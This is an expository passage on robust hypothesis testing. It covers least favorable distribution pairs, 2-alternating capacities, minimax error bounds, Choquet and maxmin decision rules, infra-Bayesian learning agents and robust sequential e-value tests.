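Larsson and colleagues consider distributions on [0, 1] with a bounded mean. Let the null hypothesis contain all those with mean at most 0.3 and the alternative all those with mean at least 0.7. The test φ(x) = x rejects with probability x after observing x. Its type I error is the mean of the null distribution, which is at most 0.3, and its type II error is also at most 0.3, so its worst-case errors sum to 0.6. No test has a smaller sum, because the null contains the distribution that gives 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and the alternative contains the one that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 0.4, so the errors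 of any test between them sum to at least 0.6.

This minimax test must randomize. A fixed rejection region has a worst-case type I error of 1 if it contains any point up to 0.3, and a worst-case type II error of 1 if it omits any point from 0.7 up. If the region avoids both and starts at c, its worst-case type I error is 0.3/c by Markov's inequality, and its worst-case type II error is similarly at least 0.3/(1−c). The sum is at least 1.2, which is worse than ignoring the data. A least favorable pair would give a fixed region with an error sum of 0.6, so no such pair exists. The two simple distributions are as close as any pair from these sets, but they are not least favorable in the 1973 sense.

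Yet v0 is 2-alternating, because v0(A) depends only on the infimum of A. So v0(A∪B) is the larger of v0(A) and v0(B), while v0(A∩B) is at most the smaller. However, the distributions bounded by v0 include every one that satisfies Markov's inequality P(X ≥ x) ≤ 0.3/x, and some of these have means as high as 0.66. Tests with fixed rejection regions have the same worst-case errors over this larger set as over the original one, but randomized tests do not.

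Hellinger balls fail for the same reason. Take the earlier null distribution P0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) on low, middle and high, and let 𝒫0 contain every distribution within squared Hellinger distance 0.02 of it. With p = P0(A), the upper probability is

v0(A) = (0.99·√p + √(0.0199·(1−p)))²

until it reaches 1. This is a concave function of p, so v0 is 2-alternating. It gives 0.20 for the high outcome and 0.54 for middle and high together. The worst distribution for the high outcome doubles its probability and shrinks the other two in proportion. The worst one for middle and high together multiplies both probabilities by 1.35. To attain both upper probabilities, Q0 would have to be (0.46, 0.34, 0.20), which v0 allows but which lies at squared distance 0.028, outside the ball.

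In *Neighborhoods as Nuisance Parameters?* (2000), Rieder credits Lucien Birgé with showing that Hellinger balls have no least favorable pairs. Fauß and colleagues report that balls defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and many other f-divergences generally have none either.

This is inconvenient, because such balls are natural models when the assumed distribution has slightly the wrong shape but there are no gross errors. *On the Equivalence of f-Divergence Balls and Density Bands in Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2018) gives a partial remedy. For any one threshold, two balls have a worst pair, and this pair is least favorable at every threshold for a different model, called a density band. A band contains all distributions whose density lies between a·p0(x) and b·p0(x), for constants a < 1 < b. Its upper probability is min(b·P0(A), 1 − a + a·P0(A)), again a concave function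 of P0(A), and the band contains every distribution whose probabilities never exceed this bound. In one example with normal distributions, Kullback–Leibler balls of radius 0.0136 and 0.0242 correspond to bands between 0.75 and 1.2 times the nominal densities.

Engineers often design a test for a single observation under a divergence ball and then apply it to many observations. The 2018 result shows that the resulting test is minimax over the bands. It gives no guarantee for the original balls, although Fauß and colleagues observe that such tests meet their specified error probabilities for most distributions in those balls.

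### Pairs for a single significance level

An investigator who has fixed the type I error in advance does not need a pair that is worst at every threshold. Augustin (1999), in *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability*, calls a pair locally least favorable at level α if some best level-α test between its two members meets two conditions. The test's type I error must be at most α over all of 𝒫0, and its power (the probability of rejecting when the alternative is true) must be lowest over 𝒫1 at Q1. Such a test is minimax at that level, by the same argument as before.

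Locally least favorable pairs exist at every level if the upper probabilities satisfy a continuity condition, even if they violate the 2-alternating inequality. The continuity condition always holds on finite spaces. In the coin example, the locally least favorable distribution has a = 2/7 at level 25% and a = 1/6 at level 75%.

Locally least favorable pairs have a disadvantage when there are several observations. Augustin knew of no rule for building a pair for n observations from pairs for one, so each sample size may require a new calculation on a space that grows exponentially with n. With a pair that is worst at every threshold, solving the problem for one observation is enough for every sample size.

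### Minimax error as a distance

Larsson and colleagues asked how small the sum of worst-case errors can be for two arbitrary sets, without requiring a least favorable pair. For any test and any P in 𝒫0 and P′ in 𝒫1, the sum is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between P and P′. Adding finite mixtures of the distributions in each set does not change a test's worst-case errors, so the bound also holds for any P and P′ in the convex hulls of the two sets.

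If all the distributions have densities with respect to one common measure, the bound is exact, so the smallest error sum is 1 minus the distance between the convex hulls. Charles Kraft published this result in 1955 and credited it to Lucien Le Cam. In the coin example, the distance from P1 to the null hypothesis is 0.2, which gives the error sum of 0.8 found above.

Many robust models have no common measure, because contamination may be concentrated at any point, and the formula can then fail badly. Let the null hypothesis contain every distribution that puts all its probability on a single point of [0, 1], and let the alternative be the uniform distribution. Every finite mixture of null distributions is concentrated on finitely many points, to which the uniform distribution gives probability zero. The distance is therefore 1, so a perfect test would exist if the formula held. But let φ(x)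 be the probability that a test rejects the null after a single observation x. The test's worst-case type I error is the largest value of φ(x), and its power is the average of φ(x), which cannot be larger, so no test does better than one that ignores the data.

The 2026 theorem corrects the formula by adding to each convex hull its limits, where convergence means that the rejection probability of every test converges. Adding these limits does not change any test's worst-case error. In the example, they include the uniform distribution, so the distance drops to 0. With this change, the smallest sum of worst-case errors equals 1 minus the distance for any two sets.

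Some of these limits are not ordinary probability distributions. For example, suppose the nth distribution in a sequence produces the number n with certainty. Any limit of this sequence gives probability 0 to every finite set of positive integers and probability 1 to the set of all positive integers. Such a limit is finitely additive, meaning that its probabilities add up over finitely many disjoint events, but they can fail to add up over infinitely many. The proof needs these limits because it switches the order of minimizing over tests and maximizing over distributions. The minimax theorem that permits the switch requires a compact set, and the ordinary distributions alone do not form one.

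Larsson and colleagues tried to avoid finitely additive measures but found an example where leaving them out gives the wrong answer. Under the null hypothesis, an observation is x or −x with equal probability, for some unknown x between 0 and 1. Under the alternative, it is uniform on [0, 1]. Every subset of the negative half counts as an event, but only the usual measurable subsets of the positive half do. The smallest error sum is ½, attained by rejecting whenever the observation is positive. If only ordinary distributions are admitted as limits, the distance is 1 and the formula gives an error sum of 0. The example depends on a set-theoretic assumption that follows from the continuum hypothesis, and it is unknown whether such an example exists without that assumption.

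Ordinary distributions are enough when both sets are convex and compact under weak convergence, as the bounded-mean sets are. The theorem still gives the smallest error sum only for one sample size, with the two errors weighted equally. The closest pair can change if the sample size or the weights change. Larsson and colleagues suspect that in general no test may attain the minimum.

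## Repeated decisions, robust choice and infra-Bayesian agents

A test is a choice between two actions, rejecting the null hypothesis and keeping it. Suppose a wrong rejection costs t and wrongly keeping the null costs 1. If φ(x) is the probability of rejecting after observing x, the worst-case loss is the largest value of

t·E_P[φ] + E_P′[1 − φ]

over all P in 𝒫0 and P′ in 𝒫1. This expression is linear in the test and linear in the pair (P, P′). On a finite space with closed, convex sets, the ordinary minimax theorem for zero-sum games therefore supplies a worst pair for any given t, but that pair may not be worst for other values of t. Against the alternative (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), for instance, the two fair coins with unknown dependence have no distribution that is worst at both t = 0.7 and t = 1.3.

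Huber and Strassen's pair of distributions is least favorable for every t. A statistician can therefore compute the likelihood ratio before anyone chooses the losses, and a later change in the losses changes only the threshold.

### Maxmin and Choquet expected utility

Worst-case reasoning also applies to choices among many actions. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn below the same bet on the first, and they do the same for black. No single probability explains this, because the values of the two bets on an urn would have to add up to $100. A credal set in which the probability of red from the second urn ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 can explain it, because the lowest expected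 payoff of either bet is then $40, compared with $50 for the first urn.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. Under their maxmin expected utility, an agent picks the action whose lowest expected utility over a credal set is highest. In the same year, Schmeidler published a different theory, Choquet expected utility, in which the agent has a capacity instead of a set of distributions. The Choquet integral of a nonnegative function f with respect to a capacity v is

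∫ v(f > s) ds, for s from 0 to ∞.

If v is an ordinary probability, this is the ordinary expectation. It gives a pessimistic value for losses if v is an upper probability, and for gains if v is a lower probability.

For any distribution Q in the set, Q(f > s) ≤ v(f > s) at every level s, so the expectation of f under Q is at most the Choquet integral. If v is 2-alternating and the set contains every distribution bounded by v, then a single distribution in the set attains the upper probability of every event f > s, because these events are nested. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) use this fact as a lemma. The expectation of f under that distribution equals the Choquet integral, so the two theories agree. On a finite space, the worst distribution then depends on f only through how it ranks the outcomes.

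The inequality fails for the two coins, and the Choquet integral of the number of heads differs from the upper expectation. Each coin is fair, so the expected number of heads is 1 under every distribution in the set, and the upper expectation is also 1. The Choquet integral adds the upper probability of at least one head, which is 1, to that of two heads, which is 0.5, and gives 1.5. With lower probabilities it gives 0.5. Suppose a ticket costs 75 cents and pays $1 per head. A maxmin agent buys it, because the expected profit is 25 cents under every distribution in the set. A Choquet agent refuses, because it values the ticket at only 50 cents.

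This example also shows why the inequality is necessary. For any two events A and B, the Choquet integral of the number that occur is v(A∪B) + v(A∩B), while the upper expectation of that number is at most v(A) + v(B). If the Choquet integral and the upper expectation always agree, v is 2-alternating.

The upper expectation and the Choquet integral can also disagree when the set is too small. For the distributions on [0, 1] with mean at most 0.3, the upper expectation of an observation is 0.3, but the Choquet integral is 0.66, because some distributions consistent with v have higher means.

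In some applications, Choquet and maxmin agents automatically agree. *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories* (Epstein and Seo, 2015) extends de Finetti's theorem on exchangeable observations to agents with Choquet expected utility. Their capacities are belief functions, which are lower probabilities of the kind in Strassen's voltmeter example, so a maxmin agent with the corresponding credal set would make the same choices.

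### Walley's objection

Peter Walley, who developed a theory of imprecise probability based on betting, saw no reason why rational beliefs should satisfy the inequality. Augustin quotes Walley's conclusion that 2-monotonicity, the same condition stated for lower probabilities, has no rationality argument in its favor "beyond its computational convenience". The coin example supports Walley's view, because someone who knows that two coins are fair and knows nothing about their dependence has not reasoned badly, and the maxmin value of the ticket is clearly better than the Choquet value.

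If a lower probability is not 2-monotone, we can enlarge its set of probabilities until the lower probability of the larger set is. *2-monotone outer approximations of coherent lower probabilities* (2018) shows how to do this by linear programming, so that the new lower probability is as close as possible to the original without adding information. There may be several solutions that cannot be improved, and the choice between them matters for testing.

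For the two coins, one solution lets the probability of heads on each coin lie anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. The enlarged null hypothesis then contains the alternative (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so no test does better than ignoring the data. Another solution keeps the first coin fair and assumes nothing about the second. A least favorable pair then exists, and its test uses only the first coin. That test is minimax for the original set with one toss but not with two.

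### Hypotheses that are credal sets

A Bayesian learner's strongest guarantees assume that one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly. This is implausible in the physical world, which contains the learner itself and other agents at least as complex. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts that lays the foundations of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of that name, builds on imprecise probability to drop this assumption. A hypothesis can be a credal set, which is true as long as the actual distribution stays inside it, even if that distribution varies.

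Kosoy gives the example of a program that sets a city's traffic lights. Residents of one neighborhood make a stable average number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the traffic lights themselves. A hypothesis can specify the average number of trips and leave open how they divide between the beach and the cinema.

Hypotheses in the full theory can be more general than credal sets, which helps when the agent updates on observations. Suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays $1 if the second of the two coins lands heads. Before the tosses, the ticket is worth 50 cents under every distribution in the set. If the agent sees the first coin and conditions every distribution on the result, the probability of heads on the second coin ranges from 0 to 1 across the set, whichever way the first coin landed. A maxmin agent would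 then sell the ticket for 10 cents, although before the tosses it could have foreseen this sale and would have rejected a plan to make it.

In the remedy described by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, each distribution carries an offset that records the expected payoff from outcomes the observation has ruled out. If the first coin lands heads and the agent had planned to keep the ticket in either case, keeping it still has a total value of 50 cents under every distribution. Selling contributes 5 cents (10 cents times the probability of reaching this point) plus the value of the ticket if the first coin lands tails, which may be zero. The lowest total for selling is therefore 5 cents, so the agent keeps the ticket.

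Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind for simple repeated decisions, and it had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning agents. The Huber–Strassen theorem does not apply directly to hypotheses with offsets, because such hypotheses are not sets of probability distributions.

### Regret against a set

Kosoy's thesis studies infra-Bayesian learning in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions called arms. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round the agent picks an arm, an imagined adversary picks a distribution from that arm's true credal set, and the agent observes an outcome and receives a reward. The adversary may use the whole history. Regret over N rounds is

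N · (the best worst-case expected reward of any arm) − (the agent's expected total reward),

with the adversary choosing the distributions that make the agent's total as small as possible. The agent therefore competes with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. This is a modest standard, but Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give a good reason for it. In some problems with several steps per episode, competing with the best action in hindsight leads to regret that grows exponentially with the episode's length.

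Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and acts on the most optimistic one. It plays that hypothesis's best arm many times and averages the outcomes. Whatever distributions the adversary picks, the average is probably close to one of the means that the true hypothesis allows, so the agent can discard hypotheses whose allowed means are too far from that average. Regret then grows no faster than D²·√N, where D is the dimension of the hypothesis class, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem's geometry.

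This result and the Huber–Strassen theorem cover different sets. Kosoy's hypotheses impose linear equations on the mean outcome. Two fair coins with unknown dependence satisfy two such equations, so they form an admissible hypothesis, although their upper probability is not 2-alternating. Other hypotheses in the class do meet Huber and Strassen's condition. One of Kosoy's examples has four outcomes and fixes the probabilities of two of them and the combined probability of the other two. A contamination neighborhood also meets the condition but usually requires inequalities, which Kosoy excluded because some simple bandit problems that use them have high regret under any algorithm.

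Appel and Kosoy allow any closed, convex set of distributions. Their method relies on the Hellinger distance, but not in the way a test between two hypotheses does. The least favorable pair is as close as two distributions from the two sets can be, so the distance between them is zero when the sets overlap. Appel and Kosoy define the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ as

max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν).

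This is zero exactly when Φ contains Ψ, but the distance from Φ to Ψ may still be large. In their algorithm, an estimator first forms a belief about what each action will produce. The agent then randomizes over actions to limit its regret under hypotheses nearly consistent with that belief. For Kosoy's linear bandits, this gives regret of order D·√T over T rounds, again up to logarithmic factors, improving the dependence on the dimension from D² to D.

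An agent can still do well when its hypotheses overlap, even though the overlap makes a test between them useless. If the adversary keeps choosing a distribution that belongs to two hypotheses, both are true, and the agent only has to earn the larger of their two worst-case values.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) addresses efficient computation, which the two papers above do not. It shows that an agent can learn one special case in polynomial time. In this case, the arms and outcomes form balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations relating the arm to the mean outcome. A simple version of the learner plays one arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. The average has an error of about 1/√n, which adds about T/√n to the regret over T rounds. The learner also has to revise its estimate in a small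 number of blocks, each of which adds at most about n. Balancing n against T/√n gives n = T^(2/3) and regret of about T^(2/3). A refined version achieves about √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. Several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard.

Kosoy's thesis cites Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 paper but not Huber and Strassen's, so the mathematics is shared, with no demonstrated influence. Kosoy and Pathak mention smoothed adversaries, who may choose only distributions whose density relative to a fixed distribution P is at most 1/σ. The upper probability of this set is Bednarski's capacity min(c·P(A), 1) with c = 1/σ, which is 2-alternating.

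The theorem also gives sample sizes for an agent that must decide between two disjoint hypotheses that satisfy its conditions. In the three-outcome example with 10% contamination, fifteen observations are enough to bring the sum of the two error probabilities down to 0.1, even when an adversary adapts to the history.

### Data that arrive one at a time

So far the number of observations has been fixed in advance. Huber's 1965 sequential test multiplies the clipped ratios and stops when the product leaves a chosen interval, but Huber gave no method for choosing the interval to achieve a given type I error. Saha and Ramdas solve this problem with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expectation is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, so a large value is evidence against the null.

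If (Q0, Q1) is a least favorable pair, its likelihood ratio π = Q1/Q0 is an e-value. For every P in 𝒫0,

E_P[π] = ∫ P(π > t) dt ≤ ∫ v0(π > t) dt = ∫ Q0(π > t) dt = E_Q0[π] ≤ 1.

The second integral is the Choquet integral of π, and the equality after it holds because Q0 attains v0 on every event π > t. The argument fails without clipping. In the three-outcome example, the original ratio of the high outcome is 6, so if all the contamination is on that outcome, the expectation of the original ratio is 0.9·1 + 0.1·6 = 1.5.

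Suppose the statistician multiplies the clipped ratios as the data arrive. If the distribution of each observation, given the past, stays in 𝒫0, the expected next value of the product is never larger than its current value. The product is then a supermartingale, like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays games that are fair or unfavorable. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The statistician can therefore look at the data after every observation and reject as soon as the product reaches 1/α, and the type I error is at most α even if an adversary adapts the contamination to the data. Saha and Ramdas also construct such tests for total variation neighborhoods and for null hypotheses that are composite before any contamination.

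Under the alternative, the logarithm of the product should grow quickly. Its lowest expected growth per observation is E_Q1[log π], the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q1 and Q0. In the three-outcome example this rate is 0.37, compared with 0.90 when the data are clean and the test uses the original ratio. For α = 0.05 the product has to reach 20, which suggests about eight observations instead of three. As ε goes to zero, the growth rate of Saha and Ramdas's test approaches the best rate for clean data.

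The same pair need not be worst for the time a test takes. In *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes*, Fauß, Poor and Zoubir (2020) minimize a weighted sum of the worst-case error probabilities and the worst-case expected number of observations, arguing that a robust test shouldn't be able to avoid mistakes by postponing its decision indefinitely. Their least favorable distributions depend on the data so far, even when the observations are independent under the original model. An adversary who wants to delay the decision has to keep the test statistic away from both thresholds, pushing it down when it is high and up when it is low, and no fixed distribution does this. Fauß and colleagues therefore prove, without using capacities, that their tests are optimal. However, Saha and Ramdas report that Quang showed in 1985 that Huber's pair is also least favorable for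 the expected sample size in the limit where the two hypotheses and the contamination shrink together.

### Adapting to easier alternatives

A minimax test is built for the hardest alternative and may waste evidence when the truth is easier to detect. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, take the null hypothesis to be a total variation neighborhood of a distribution on d outcomes, and the alternative to be everything outside it. The best possible growth rate against a particular alternative S is

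Γ(S) = inf {KL(S‖R) : R in the null hypothesis},

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If S were known, the best e-value would again be a clipped likelihood ratio, with clips that depend on S. The test estimates S from past observations, computes the clipped ratio for that estimate and applies it to the next observation. Each factor is a valid e-value whatever the estimate, so a poor estimate slows the test without raising its type I error.

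When every outcome has positive probability under S, the expected number of observations before rejection is about log(1/α)/Γ(S) for small α. To leading order, no test with the same type I error can reject sooner on average. Averaging this e-process with a second one keeps the test efficient for alternatives very close to the null.

The three-outcome example shows how an adaptive test can do better. Let the null hypothesis be the total variation neighborhood of radius 0.1 around (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A minimax test against the neighborhood of the same radius around (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) multiplies likelihood ratios of 0.4, 1 and 2.5 for the three outcomes. If the data instead come from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the logarithm of this product has an expected growth of zero, while the adaptive test's growth rate approaches 0.39.

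When the data do come from (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), adapting raises the long-run growth rate only from 0.46 to 0.50, and the test must first estimate the distribution. Saha and Ramdas show that having to estimate it lowers the expected logarithm of the adaptive product by at most log C(n+d−1, d−1) after n observations with d possible outcomes, which is about 5 for n = 17 and d = 3. For α = 0.05, their bound guarantees that this expected logarithm reaches log 20 by the 17th observation. The expected logarithm of the minimax product reaches log 20 by the seventh.
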